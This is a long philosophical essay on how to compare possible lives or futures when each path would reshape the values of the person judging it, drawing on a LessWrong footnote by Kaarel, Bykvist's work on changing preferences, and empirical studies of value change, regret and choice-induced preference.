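# Comparing possible futures when each would change who judges them

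## The child who could take four paths

Some choices change the person who makes them. Someone who spends thirty years writing music forms opinions about what a life is for, and would probably have formed different ones by building bridges instead. This makes such choices hard to assess. People can compare two holidays by asking which better suits their existing tastes, but if two lives would each give them different tastes, they first have to decide which tastes to judge by. The problem arises in the philosophy of well-being, in decision theory, and in the ethics of the far future, where the choice changes a whole civilisation.

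Here, a path is a course of development that changes both what a person or society does and what they value. A standpoint is the set of values and understanding someone uses to judge lives or futures. Going down a path involves moving from one standpoint to another.

### A footnote about growing up

Kaarel, who writes on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes the problem briefly in the fifth footnote of a note titled *on seeing the difference between profound and meaningless radically alien futures*. Kaarel remarks that a child could grow up to be a mathematician, a philosopher, an engineer or a composer, "thinking in each case that the other paths would ...". The note does not return to this example.

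The footnote is attached to a parenthesis in an argument about the far future. Kaarel compares a future in which humanity spends a million years growing into "galaxy-beings" with one in which alien AIs replace people, and grants that someone today who watched videos of either would see mostly nonsense. Kaarel's main reply is that watching videos is a bad test, and that a better one would be to think through the decisions that led to that world in the order its inhabitants made them. You would hear the arguments, become clever enough to follow them and maybe try some of the experiences. After a million years of this, you might see far more value in the human future than you did at first.

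If you did all that thinking alone, Kaarel expects that you would probably still find the world in the videos rather empty compared with what it could have been, even if you had come to understand it quite well. But you would probably also find other isolated "rollouts" of your own reflection silly, where a rollout is one run of a process from a given starting point. Kaarel guesses that if the same person did this thinking twice, in two sealed rooms, for long enough, each of the two resulting people would look at the other and wonder what went wrong. The example of the child with four possible careers makes this guess feel familiar, but it doesn't show whether long reflection really does diverge in this way.

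The analogy of the child is needed only if the outside observer would study the human future carefully and still dislike it. In the footnote just before the analogy, Kaarel tells readers who think the observer would come to like that future that they can stop there, because for them the argument is already complete.

### The argument in four steps

Kaarel never writes out an argument from the child to the future. A reconstruction needs something like this:

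1. A path shapes the judge. The adult who looks back on the choice has values that the choice helped to form. Kaarel relies on this in the footnote without stating it.
2. Each judge ranks their own path first. Kaarel states this for the four careers, and offers it as a guess for the isolated rollouts.
3. All the paths may still be valuable. This step is reconstruction. Kaarel expects a human future to hold projects whose worth people today cannot yet see, but does not say whether the child's four possible lives are all good ones.
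4. So a bad verdict from another path is weak evidence that a life, or a future, is bad. This is reconstruction too, though it is hard to see how else the child would help with the harder case.

The pattern in step 2 needs a name: self-favouring verdicts. Taken as a law it is plainly false, since there are engineers who wish they had been musicians. Kaarel only writes that you *could* grow up this way. The argument can live with exceptions as long as the tendency is strong, and a little probability theory shows why. Let V be a bad verdict on a life from someone who took a different path. How far V should move anybody depends on the ratio

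P(V | the life is bad) / P(V | the life is good).

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that people on other paths condemn 99 per cent of bad lives and 95 per cent of good ones. A bad life is then only about 1.04 times as likely to be condemned as a good one. An onlooker who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the composer's life was bad, and then heard the mathematician call it a waste, should move to about 51 per cent. The mathematician may be sincere and even right, but would very likely have condemned the life even if it were good.

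People's praise for the path they took is weaker evidence for the same reason. If nearly all composers end up glad they composed, one more glad composer tells us little about whether engineering would have been better. We learn more from unexpected verdicts, such as that of a composer who has had a good career but concludes, on reflection, that they should have become an engineer.

Step 3 keeps the probability that the other life is good above zero, but doesn't raise it. Someone with independent grounds for thinking composition worthless could accept all four steps and still think so. The argument removes one reason for calling a strange life or future bad, but anyone who wants to call it good needs other reasons.

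### How a life's value can depend on the person who lives it

Kaarel rejects relativism, which Step 3 can also seem to invite. Relativism here is the view that a life is good or bad only relative to some standpoint and that no standpoint is more correct than any other. Kaarel says the observer of the far future has no duty to defer to its inhabitants, and may well be right to think that "stuff has really gone off the rails" there. In a separate LessWrong comment, Kaarel explains why with an example from arithmetic. Someone working out 2+2 is working out what 2+2 is, not what they would conclude if they tried. On this view, a conclusion about a life isn't true just because a judge reached it, however long the judge took.

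The composer's attitudes do matter to how good the composer's life is, and they could matter in two ways that are easy to confuse.

A person's values can play two roles in judging how good their life is. They can be part of what makes the life good. If two composers write the same music, but one loves the work and the other hates every hour at the desk, the first has the better life, partly because of that love. Values can also be the standard by which the life is judged, rather than part of what makes it good. The same composer's life counts as good by the composer's values and poor by the mathematician's.

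Philosophers have drawn a similar distinction about well-being, or prudential value, which is how good a life is for the person who lives it. *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value* (Van Weelden, 2018) distinguishes two versions of the theory that a life goes well for someone to the extent that they get what they want. On the "combo view", what is good for the composer is the combination of wanting to write the quartet and writing it. On the "object view", the good thing is that the quartet gets written. The composer's desire is not part of that good, but it explains why the quartet is good for the composer and would do little for somebody else. Van Weelden prefers the object view because people almost always care about the quartet itself, not the combination of the quartet and their desire for it.

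If attitudes are ingredients, relativism doesn't follow. A mathematician who finds quartets tedious can accept, without changing taste, that this person longed to write quartets, wrote them, and has a better life for it. Similarly, peanuts are bad for people with a peanut allergy, no matter who is asked. Van Weelden goes further and argues that the combo view is really an objective theory, because it makes the compound good for the composer whether or not the composer has any attitude towards it.

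Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, makes a similar point without either view. He argues that what is good for a person is relational, because it depends on what that person is like, but that the facts it depends on are as objective as facts about stones. He also answers an objection that applies to the composer. After twenty years of training, a composer needs things, such as silence in the mornings and players who can manage the score, that the same person would never have needed as an engineer. The objection is that a good created by past choices is too subjective to count as a fact. Railton replies that our weight, income and whereabouts also depend on past choices. Those choices change what is good for us through their actual effects on us, not through our wishes.

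The measuring rod is more troublesome, although it does not by itself introduce relativism. If each life is judged by the desires of the person living it, there is again a fact about how well the composer is doing. The difficulty comes with the lives that nobody went on to lead. Van Weelden grants that the two views agree about how well off any actual person is, but notes that they might differ over unrealised prospects. A review published by the Brown Electronic Article Review Service (BEARS) shows how they can. It discusses a debate between the philosophers Rabinowicz and Österberg about preference utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right act is the one that best satisfies people's preferences. The reviewer points out that the object view, as Rabinowicz defends it, makes whatever people *actually* want valuable even in imagined circumstances where nobody wants it.

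Suppose the child became a mathematician and now asks how good her life as a composer would have been. The actual-desires rule judges that life by her present wish for theorems, which it would not satisfy, so the life scores badly. Had she become a composer, the same rule would have marked down the mathematician's life. Each adult gets a verdict in her own favour because of which desires the rule counts, without having learned anything about either life. Österberg's side, which matches the combo view, would count the desires she would have had as a composer, and the unlived life may then do rather well. That seems the right measure if the question is how good the life would have been for her.

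Reviewers in a second BEARS piece on the same debate find neither view plausible, and anyone who doubts that well-being consists in getting what you want may agree with them. The point about ingredients still holds, because it depends only on the premise that loving your work makes your life go better. People who think friendship or knowledge also makes a life go better can accept that premise.

### Worse in what way?

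When the engineer thinks that composing "would have been much worse", there are at least three things the engineer might mean.

The first is that it would have been worse for the person who lived it. This is the question about well-being, and the four futures need not be equally good for the child. Railton describes an undergraduate who thinks himself cut out for mathematics, takes courses in both mathematics and philosophy, and comes to prefer philosophy, which in fact suits his aptitudes and attitudes better. There was already a fact about which subject suited him, and he discovered it by taking the courses. Likewise, a child with a tin ear may have a poor future as a composer, whatever the resulting composer would have come to believe.

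Or the engineer might mean that composing would have been worse overall, counting everyone's interests and every kind of value. The engineer's drains may save a thousand lives and leave the engineer bored for forty years. Railton keeps what is good overall quite strictly separate from what is good for a particular person. He allows that some people may be made in such a way that rather unattractive things are essential to their flourishing, and he would sooner call such things immoral or philistine than deny that they are good for those people.

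The last possibility is that composing would have been the wrong choice, given what anyone knew at the time. That is a separate question from how good the life would have been, since even a reckless choice can turn out well.

The four adults quarrel partly because they are answering different questions. If the composer says "I would have been miserable in an office" and the engineer says "nobody ever drank clean water because of a string quartet", they haven't contradicted each other, because the composer is talking about personal happiness and the engineer about benefit to others. The remaining conflict is between people who answer the same question differently, and there may be less of it than the footnote suggests.

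Separating the two questions also exposes a gap in the reconstructed argument. Careers bring the first question to mind, because people naturally hear "much worse" as "much worse for me". Whether a whole future is bad is a question of the second kind. A world could be full of people whose lives go well for them and still be a poor use of a galaxy, so the argument needs another step to get from how well lives go for the people living them to how good the whole future is.

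### Before the choice and after it

The answer to the third question depends on when someone asks it. Judging a choice before it happens (*ex ante*) means using the information and values available at that point, while judging it afterwards (*ex post*) means using those that came later. After someone decides whether to take an umbrella, only their information changes, because they learn whether it rained. After the child takes a path, values change too, so the composer who looks back at fifty knows more than the child did and also judges by different values. Neither approval nor regret at fifty would show whether the child chose well at eight.

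Kaarel uses the earlier kind of judgement to describe the human future, which by assumption came about through steps that were mostly "ex ante fairly legitimate". This is weaker support than it seems, because a series of steps can lead to a dreadful outcome even if each was reasonable from where the last one ended. Kaarel recognises this and explicitly declines to say that any sequence of reasonable-seeming steps is fine.

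Kaarel suspects that people forget how much they care when they look at a distant world from outside, as if assigning a value to a region of space and time. You may badly want a family but feel little about whether the universe should contain someone like you who has one. Kaarel also imagines a less detached outsider, a clone of you that makes a single life choice on your behalf, with ordinary information, and then ceases to exist. The clone has your present values and will never acquire your later ones, so it can only judge the choice beforehand. Kaarel thinks it could still choose reasonably well.

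People usually make these decisions a few at a time, and in another comment Kaarel defends doing so. Kaarel thinks questions about whom to become, such as which subject to study, deserve thought as they come up, and would usually not want to settle them by any criterion stated in advance, beyond loose principles like "I should be learning". This is sensible enough advice for the child, but the person who decides at eighteen whether to go to the conservatoire will already have been shaped by ten years of piano lessons.

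## How a path shapes the person who judges it

Kaarel's example assumes that each of the four careers would turn the child into an adult who thinks little of the other three. This psychological claim sounds right, and most people could probably name a mathematician like that. But a composer could come to rank composing first in several ways, and only some of them make the composer's judgment worth much.

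### Learning, attachment and rationalisation

A composer with twenty years of training who thinks composing was by far the best of her four possible lives may have learned to perceive things in music that she once missed. At eight she heard a tune, and now she also hears that the cello plays the same tune upside down and that the harmony keeps delaying the chord she expects. If music really is as good as she finds it, she knows something about the composer's life that neither her eight-year-old self nor the engineer she could have become is in a position to know.

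She may also have become attached to a particular piano, a teacher who has since died, and the four friends who premiered her first quartet. She wouldn't trade them for equally good replacements, any more than a parent would trade a child.

Or she may be rationalising. She once wanted to build bridges and giving that up hurt, so it is more comfortable to believe that bridges are dull. If she had given up music instead, she would now believe that music is dull.

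The composer's verdict deserves the most weight if it reflects what she learned about music. She would probably have found less in twenty years of listening if there were little to hear. Those years taught her nothing about engineering, though, so they support her praise of composing but not her belief that engineering would have been much worse.

Attachment can make her life go better, but it is little evidence of how the lives compare. As an engineer she would have had other friends and another teacher, and she would have been just as unwilling to trade them. Rationalisation is no evidence at all, since she would have found fault with whichever life she gave up. This is partly why philosophers distrust adaptive preferences, which have adjusted to the options a person ended up with.

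A real composer has probably done some of all this and can't easily tell how much. In *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, a survey of how economists explain unstable preferences, Jacobs (2016) notes that people often learn from experience without noticing, so they may be unable to say whether they behave differently because they learned something or because their tastes changed. Jacobs adds that people who like to think of themselves as consistent may attribute a real change of taste to new circumstances. So when the composer says she has simply learned to hear better, she could be mistaken in a way that flatters her.

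### Setting out to value what you cannot yet appreciate

How this sort of learning gets started is a puzzle. Someone who already hears what is good in classical music doesn't need a music appreciation class, but someone who doesn't hear it seems to have no reason to take one. The philosopher Agnes Callard takes up this puzzle in her book *Aspiration*. It also comes up in *Agnes Callard on the Theory of Everything* (2018), an interview on the podcast Conversations with Tyler, as the question of how people get themselves to care about things they don't yet care about.

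Callard's example is a student who enrols in a class on classical music. She suspects she is missing a good deal in the music, though she couldn't say what, and symphonies mostly send her to sleep. She can't yet hear enough to say she is there because music is wonderful, but the credits alone don't explain why she picked this class. So she gets herself to listen by using motives she already has. She promises herself chocolate if she stays awake to the end, or works for the grade, or pictures herself as the kind of person who goes to concerts.

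Unlike a music lover, a student who is learning to appreciate music may need a reward such as chocolate to keep listening. She would drop any motive that stopped helping her to hear more, whereas a classmate who only wants the credits would be happy to pass the exam without hearing the music at all. As she listens, she starts to notice more, which gives her a somewhat better reason to listen, and the chocolate matters less. If all goes well, she ends up listening for the sake of the music and can see what she was after at the start.

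Callard calls the student's early reasons *proleptic*, meaning that they anticipate a reason she doesn't fully have yet. In the chapter *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard stresses that the student knows her appreciation is defective and feels the need to improve it. Callard argues that proleptic reasons are a problem for internalism, the view that you have reason to do only what you could reach by reasoning well from your current desires. She also argues that learning to value something new is not a way of satisfying the values you already have. An internalist might answer that the student already wants to appreciate whatever is worth appreciating, and that the class serves this desire. But a desire that general would give her just as much reason to take a class on chess or wine.

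Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, criticises both Callard's treatment of the music student and the idea that she has a "partial grasp" of music's value. The idea of a partial grasp is somewhat awkward. An ordinary reason might be enough to get the student to class if she can already hear some of what is good in music, but if she can hear none of it, it is hard to see how the value of music could be guiding her. Callard needs her to be somewhere in between, which sounds like how most people start learning an instrument.

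The process is also slow. Thomason's *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book, gives the example of people who decide to become parents. They imagine having children, read about it and watch how other people's children behave, and they are already partway through a longer change when they say "let's go for it." Becoming a parent or a composer therefore looks less like a single transformative experience, one that teaches what nobody could know beforehand or changes what a person values.

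If Callard is right, the composer's high opinion of music can come from a long effort to hear it better, and not just from having happened to become a composer. But the effort doesn't guarantee that there was something to hear. A recruit to a cult may sense that the leader's teaching is deeper than she can yet follow, and work through all the same steps as the music student to understand it. Callard's account also covers only the path taken. The years a student spends learning to appreciate music don't teach her what engineers admire in a bridge.

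### Do people grow into their work or choose work that fits?

Composers and engineers might disagree about the good life only because different sorts of people enter those careers. If so, we could not infer from their disagreement what one child would think after each career. The example works only if careers change people, and psychologists have tried to measure how much they do.

*Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions* (Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues, 2014) followed three groups of people who had chosen to change their lives. Participants rated how important various principles were to them, and the researchers grouped the answers into ten broad values, such as power, benevolence, conformity and self-direction (independence in thought and action). The researchers examined whether people's values fitted their new setting from the start, and whether the fit improved.

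| Group | Length of study | Difference from the comparison group at the start | Later change in the relevant values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 police trainees in England | 9 months | 7% | Not significant |
| 131 psychology and 65 business students in England | Start of first year to start of third | 20% | Not significant |
| 151 Polish migrants to Britain | 18 months | 28% | 44% |

The percentages are roughly the share of the variation in people's answers that goes with each difference or change. Bardi and colleagues report them as *d*, which normally stands for another measure, but their test statistics show that the values are partial eta squared, a share of variance.

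In their second week, the police trainees already valued conformity and power more, and self-direction less, than 912 British people of similar ages. Nine months later, after they had worked with experienced officers, those values had not changed significantly. The psychology students cared more than the business students about other people's welfare and less about power. To check whether the first weeks of university had caused this difference, Bardi and colleagues also surveyed 107 prospective students 8 to 11 months before their courses began. The future psychologists and managers already differed by the same 20 per cent.

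Only the migrants clearly changed. They arrived with values unlike those of people in Poland, and over eighteen months their overall profile moved closer to that of British people, with the gap shrinking from 31 to 16 per cent. But they ended up valuing self-direction more than the British did, so they were not simply fitting in. Bardi and colleagues suggest that values change when many parts of life change at once. A police officer who likes thinking for herself can still do so outside work, but a migrant has a new job, language and social circle together.

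This seems to count against the idea that a career remakes the person who follows it, but the study can't settle the matter. It lasted nine months, far less than a thirty-year career, and a sample of 39 people will usually miss a small change. The ten values are also very broad. A composer and an engineer could both prize achievement and self-direction and give identical answers on the questionnaire, yet each think the other had wasted their life.

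Other researchers have found the opposite. In *Attraction-Selection and Socialization of Work Values*, a study of panel data, people's work values hardly predicted whether they would take jobs in public schools. After people started work, however, money and job security became more important to them.

Much larger samples suggest that selection and change both happen and that both are small. *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations* (Rossetti, Biemann and Dlouhy, 2025) used a German panel from 2005 to 2017 to compare the personalities of pairs of workers. It measured traits such as openness and extraversion, not values. People with similar personalities tended to enter similar occupations, but personality, age and gender together explained only about 0.3 per cent of the variation in how similar those occupations were. People who stayed in similar occupations also grew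 more alike. Between 2005 and 2009, after allowing for starting differences, the personality gap between two people at opposite ends of the occupational scale became about 0.45 points wider than the gap between two people in the same occupation. The average gap between two workers was about 23 points.

By adulthood, broad values seem fairly settled whatever job people do. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues) followed 270 people for eight years, starting when they were aged 20 to 28. Those who cared more than their peers about a given value mostly still did four years later. The average correlation was 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. *Continuity and Change in Values in Midlife* (Stockard, Carpenter and Kahle, 2014) followed people in midlife for nine years and found no connection between changes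 in their values and the good and bad events they reported.

These participants were all adults or nearly so, while Kaarel's example begins with a child. If a path changes a person mostly between the ages of eight and eighteen, during the years of piano lessons and maths competitions, the change would look like self-selection in a study of first-year students.

### Liking what you chose

Evidence about rationalisation mostly comes from much smaller choices. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm had 225 women students rate household goods such as toasters, let each choose one of two as a gift, and then had them rate everything again. On average, they rated the product they had chosen more highly than before and the one they had turned down less highly. Psychologists call this the spreading of alternatives and have usually explained it by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs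 that clash, such as "I turned down the radio" and "the radio was very good".

More than fifty years later, Chen and Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the ratings could spread even if nobody changed their mind, because ratings are imprecise. Suppose a student's true liking is 6.5 for the toaster and 5.5 for the radio, but she first rates both a 6. She takes the toaster, which reveals a preference her first ratings didn't show. If her second ratings are accurate, the toaster goes up half a point and the radio goes down half a point. The ratings have spread by a whole point, though she likes both things as much as before.

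One way to meet the objection is to add a control group who rate everything twice and only then choose. Their choices also reveal hidden preferences, but come too late to affect the ratings. If ratings of the chosen and rejected options move further apart among people who choose between the two rounds, the extra spread must come from choosing. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 studies, with 2,191 participants in all, that dealt with the problem in this or another way. They found an effect of 0.40 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49, and no evidence that publication bias had produced it. So the effect seems real and moderate in size.

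Choosing an option may not always make people like it more. *Does choice change preferences?* reports a large preregistered experiment that in effect randomised the first choice, so a participant's choice was not evidence that they already liked the option. Participants chose between gambles for real money, and did not later favour the options they had picked. Perhaps it is harder for people to talk themselves into liking a gamble with stated odds than into liking a toaster.

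When choosing does change preferences, the cause may be something other than dissonance. Lee and Holyoak (2024) discuss the change in terms of value refinement, in which people work out more exactly what the options are worth to them. For example, someone forced to choose between two holidays may think carefully about both for the first time. On this account, their later ratings would be better informed than their earlier ones, so some apparent rationalisation would be learning.

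None of these experiments involves giving up a career. A composer has far more to justify than someone who turned down a radio, and has had decades to do it, so the effect could be much bigger. But she has also had decades to find out that she was wrong, which could make the effect smaller.

### Expecting to stay the same

People also seem to underestimate how much they will change. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. Some reported how much they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. At every age, people thought they had changed a lot but would change relatively little from now on.

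This compares predictions with memories, so the gap could appear even if people's predictions were fine, because they may exaggerate how much they used to be different. *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, a 2026 paper in Communications Psychology, instead compares beliefs about change with measured change. According to the news site Silicon Canals, people had a rough idea of which characteristics change most, with a correlation of 0.59 between perceived and measured net change. But they repeatedly judged the five main personality traits to be more stable than they are. These beliefs were about how traits change in general rather than about people's own futures, but the result also suggests that people underestimate change.

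An eighteen-year-old choosing between music and engineering will therefore tend to assume that her tastes will stay roughly the same. The fifty-year-old composer may be making the same mistake when she treats her verdict on the other careers as final. Neither finding shows that the *path* causes the change, though. If everyone grows much fonder of gardening between thirty and sixty, the composer and the engineer will both change without becoming less alike.

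### Do people think the other lives would have been much worse?

Assigning paths at random would help show whether people approve of whatever path they end up on. The economist Steven Levitt came close to doing this in *Heads or Tails* (2016). He set up a website where people who were stuck on a decision could toss a virtual coin, and he surveyed them two and six months later. The site recorded 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about whether to quit a job.

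Many people ignored the coin, but not all. On important decisions, those whose coin favoured a change were about 11 percentage points more likely to make one. Since chance alone separated the two groups, Levitt could estimate what the change did to people whom the coin had swayed:

effect of changing = (difference in average happiness between the two groups) / (difference in the share who changed)

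For important decisions, the estimated gain in happiness at six months was 2.15 points on a ten-point scale, with a standard error of 0.65, from 2,874 people. This estimate comes from dividing the difference in happiness between the two groups, only about a quarter of a point, by 0.112, which makes both the difference and any error in it about nine times as large. For quitting a job, the estimate was 5.2 points, with a standard error of 2.3. That is hard to believe as it stands, especially because the published article, Levitt (2020), describes a seven-point scale.

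The published article also reports that, after two months, people whose coin had favoured a change were more likely than the others to think they had decided correctly and to say they would make the same choice again. If people simply approved of whatever they ended up doing, the two groups should have been about equally satisfied, so their judgments seem to have partly reflected how things had gone.

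People may rationalise harder after a change, because staying put feels less like a decision. To address this, Levitt used ratings from friends whom some participants had named in advance. At six months, people who had made a change were about 0.64 points happier than those who hadn't, both in their own ratings and in their friends'. That comparison is only a correlation, and too few friends answered for Levitt to repeat the coin-toss estimate with their ratings. His participants were also unusual. They tended to be young, educated and male, many had come through his *Freakonomics* podcast and blog, and they were willing to let a coin help decide whether to leave a job or a partner.

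The question closest to the child's was what to study at university, and 959 people tossed a coin over it. Levitt left them out of his happiness estimates because neither option counted as carrying on as before. He estimated that going back to school had almost exactly zero effect on happiness at six months, but the standard error was 1.28 points, so the data are consistent with either a large gain or a large loss.

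Studies of regret bear more directly on the claim that other careers would have been "much worse". In *What We Regret Most ... and Why*, Roese and Summerville (2005) combined studies of Americans' biggest regrets and found that education ranked first and career second. This ranking doesn't show how many people regret their careers, since someone with a happy life can still name a biggest regret. The US Federal Reserve's household survey for 2021 provides more direct evidence. Almost half of the people who had studied humanities or arts said they would choose a different field if they could start again, compared with about a quarter of those who had studied engineering.

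In the German panel, Rossetti and colleagues found that about 41 per cent of people left their occupation between 2005 and 2009 (4,424 left and 6,275 stayed). People leave for better pay or a promotion, or because of a bad back, and many would probably say they had been right to start where they did. Still, an adult who has just retrained as a teacher evidently doesn't think every other career would have been much worse.

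Kaarel's premise is therefore true of some adults and false of many others. It may be true of fewer than these figures suggest, because someone who doesn't regret choosing engineering may think composing would have been just as good. The difference in regret between fields also matters, because engineers and arts graduates should regret their choices about equally often if their verdicts reflected only which path they took. Part of that difference is probably about salaries, in which case people are partly judging how engineers and artists get paid, not whether engineering is better than art.

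## Comparing lives when each sets its own standard

Many adults regret the career they chose, but suppose this child would not, and each of the four possible adults would think their own life clearly the best. Anyone who wants to know which life would be best for the child then has to decide how to combine four sets of opinions.

Let u_i(j) be the rating that the adult produced by path i gives to life j, where a higher number means a better life. With invented numbers, the ratings might look like this:

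| Judge | Mathematician's life | Philosopher's life | Engineer's life | Composer's life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematician | 90 | 40 | 50 | 30 |
| Philosopher | 45 | 80 | 25 | 40 |
| Engineer | 50 | 20 | 85 | 30 |
| Composer | 35 | 45 | 30 | 95 |

Each row holds one adult's opinions of all four lives, and each column holds all four adults' opinions of one life. The highest number in every row is on the diagonal because every adult ranks their own life first.

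One way to compare the lives is to rate each by the person who lives it, so that life j scores u_j(j). The scores are then 90, 80, 85 and 95, and the composer's life comes first. Call this the diagonal rule. Another way is to average the four judges, so that life j scores

[u_M(j) + u_P(j) + u_E(j) + u_C(j)] / 4.

The mathematician's life now comes first with 55, followed by the composer's with 48.75, the engineer's with 47.5 and the philosopher's with 46.25. Composing loses because the other three adults rate it very low, while the philosopher and the engineer rate mathematics a little higher. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew defends using a weighted average for decisions of this kind.

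Both rules assume that numbers from different people measure the same thing, but the composer may just score generously. If we multiply her whole row by 0.8, she gives the four lives 28, 36, 24 and 76. Her ranking and the relative sizes of the gaps stay the same. But the scores on the diagonal become 90, 80, 85 and 76, so the mathematician's life comes first and the composer's comes last.

The mathematician's life still has the highest average after this change, at 53.25, but multiplying the composer's original row by 1.5 instead would put composing ahead of mathematics, by about 60.6 to 59.4. Subtracting ten points from each of her original ratings lowers every average by 2.5 and leaves their order the same, but it puts the mathematician first under the diagonal rule. So to use averages, we need to know that a one-point difference means as much for one judge as for another. For the diagonal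 rule, we need to know whether the composer's 95 stands for a higher opinion of her life than the mathematician's 90 does of his.

### What could supply a common scale

We can't learn this from the adults' choices. In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve shows how to derive ratings from choices, using the example of Paul, who could be an artist or a banker. The outcome Paul likes best gets a 1 and the one he likes least gets a 0. To rate any other outcome, we imagine a gamble between the best and the worst. The rating is the chance of the best outcome at which Paul would find the gamble and the outcome equally attractive. With his artist's values, Paul thinks best of being a successful artist and worst of being a struggling artist who has a banker's values. If he would swap life as a struggling artist with artist's values for the gamble only if it gave at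 least a 0.8 chance of the best outcome, that life gets 0.8.

Paul's choices fix only the relative sizes of the gaps between his ratings. The 0 and the 1 are a convention, and a scale from 0 to 80 would describe his choices equally well. So the composer's row can shrink by a fifth without changing what she would choose.

The convention of setting everyone's best outcome at 1 and worst at 0 could perhaps serve as the common scale, but it makes the diagonal rule useless for the four careers. Each adult's best life is their own, so all four lives score 1. This tie comes from the scaling and doesn't show that the lives are equally good or on a par (comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal). Including success and failure in each career, as Voorhoeve does for Paul, would break the tie, since a struggling composer might score 0.8 and a successful engineer 1. But the score would then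 measure how close people came to the best life they could imagine, which an engineer with modest hopes would reach fairly easily.

The four adults might also share some deeper standard. Voorhoeve describes a woman who cares only about pleasure. She plans a fish dinner for her birthday, but by the time the day arrives she prefers steak. Her taste has changed, but she still wants whatever gives her the most pleasure, so we can compare the dinners by how much pleasure each would give her. We could compare the careers in the same way if all four adults cared only about enjoyment, but a mathematician who thinks theorems matter more than enjoyment would reject the comparison.

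Voorhoeve himself suggests a list of goods that people with different values can all recognise, such as health, leisure, time with family and friends, and success in one's main endeavours. The list would also include whatever helps people keep or develop the values they want to have. It provides a common scale, but only by giving each good the same weight for everyone, whereas a composer might gladly give up some health for a better symphony. Voorhoeve replies that no measure based on preferences can fully respect a person's own view once that view can change, so a shared list may be as close as we can get.

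### The fiddler and the reluctant spouse

The philosopher Krister Bykvist has defended the diagonal rule in a series of papers. One of them, *Jagträd och välfärd* (2018), begins with a "tree of selves" much like Kaarel's example, with a childhood as the trunk and a pianist, a composer and a crane driver in the branches.

*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist 2007) contains the fullest version of the argument here and starts from two cases. In the first, a philosopher can take a teaching job in Oxford or move to Sweden and play folk fiddle for a living, and will come to prefer whichever life they choose. In the second, if you marry, you will develop perfectionist ideas about marriage, decide that yours falls short and prefer to be single. If you stay single, your standards will be lower and you will prefer to be married.

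In Bykvist's numbers, a positive rating means you favour a life, a negative rating means you disfavour it, and zero means you are neutral. The table gives his ratings for both kinds of case and for a third that he uses in his main argument. The last two columns show the results of applying the two rules.

| Case | Ratings of lives 1 and 2 if you lead life 1 | Ratings of lives 1 and 2 if you lead life 2 | Diagonal scores | Averages |
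|---|---|---|---|---|
| You prefer the life you lead | 0, −2 | 6, 8 | 0 and 8 | 3 and 3 |
| You prefer the life you don't lead | −2, 0 | 8, 6 | −2 and 6 | 3 and 3 |
| You prefer life 1 either way | 0, −2 | 8, 6 | 0 and 6 | 4 and 2 |

Suppose life 1 in the middle row is marriage. The diagonal rule then favours staying single. If you stayed single, you would always think marriage would have been nicer, but you would like your life, whereas you would dislike your life if you married. Averaging gives a tie, because the single person's high opinion of marriage offsets the married person's low one.

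### The inconsistency argument

Bykvist finds a contradiction in the bottom row. To illustrate his numbers, suppose a woman can stay in her home town or emigrate, and will prefer life at home whichever she chooses. If she stays, she will feel neutral about her life and dislike the thought of living abroad. If she emigrates, she will like her life abroad but think she would have liked life at home even more.

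Bykvist's argument has two main premises:

1. A life is good for you if and only if you would favour it while leading it. He calls this World-Bound Well-Being.
2. If you would prefer one life to another whichever of the two you led, it is better for you. He calls this Dominance.

The first premise implies that the woman's life abroad is good for her and her life at home is not. A life that isn't good for her can't leave her better off than one that is, so home is not better. But the second premise implies that home is better, because she prefers it in both lives, so the premises contradict each other. Bykvist (2010), in *Can unstable preferences provide a stable standard of well-being?*, replaces the second premise with the claim that you must prefer what is better for you. The woman's case is a problem for that claim too, since life abroad is better by the first premise and she doesn't prefer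 it in either life.

Bykvist gives up Dominance. Giving it up seems right for this woman, because when she is homesick, she longs for a life that would have left her indifferent. Dominance can also rank lives in a circle. Suppose that whoever leads life A ranks the three lives B, A, C from best to worst, whoever leads B ranks them C, B, A, and whoever leads C ranks them A, C, B. Each ranking is consistent. But by Dominance, B is better than A, because whoever leads either of those two lives prefers B. For the same reason, C is better than B, and A is better than C.

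This produces no contradiction in the child's case, because dominance applies only where two selves agree about which of their lives is better, and the mathematician and the composer never agree. But the question of whose opinions should count still applies.

### Which opinions count

Bykvist considers several ways of taking the other selves' preferences into account. Better information might make the selves agree. If you knew you would dislike being married, you might stop wanting to marry, but only if your wish depended on your still having it later. Someone who thinks marriage is sacred may want to be married even if they will come to resent it. People can also want to be honest in old age even if they will have become liars who don't care.

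We could also say that composing is better relative to the composer's values and worse relative to the mathematician's. That avoids the contradiction but doesn't tell the child which life is better. Or we could go by the preferences the person actually ends up with, but Bykvist objects that this makes the best choice depend on the choice itself. You would have to know what you were going to do before you could work out what to do, and then you would have nothing left to decide.

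Averaging has a different fault, which is that adding another possible life can change how two others rank. If the child could also have become a farmer, who would rate the mathematician's life at 10 and the composer's at 60, this fifth judge would bring the averages to 46 for mathematics and 51 for composing, putting composing ahead. It is hard to believe that the possibility of farming makes a composer's life better than a mathematician's. Bykvist raises the same problem with a third life in which the person's opinions reverse the order of the other two.

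Bykvist's ratings already include regret, which seems a better reason to look beyond the diagonal. He agrees that regret can matter, and if the composer often wishes she had been an engineer, that surely makes her life worse. But the ratings are of whole lives, so the composer's rating of her own life covers both what it is like to compose and what it is like to regret it. Subtracting more for regret would count it twice.

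He concludes that how good a life is for you depends on how you feel about it while leading it, not on how you would have felt about it if you had never led it. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, had already reached the same conclusion about what you prudentially ought to do. In the four-career table, only the four numbers on the diagonal matter. The other twelve, such as the mathematician's 30 for composing, are irrelevant because they measure how a person in one career feels about another.

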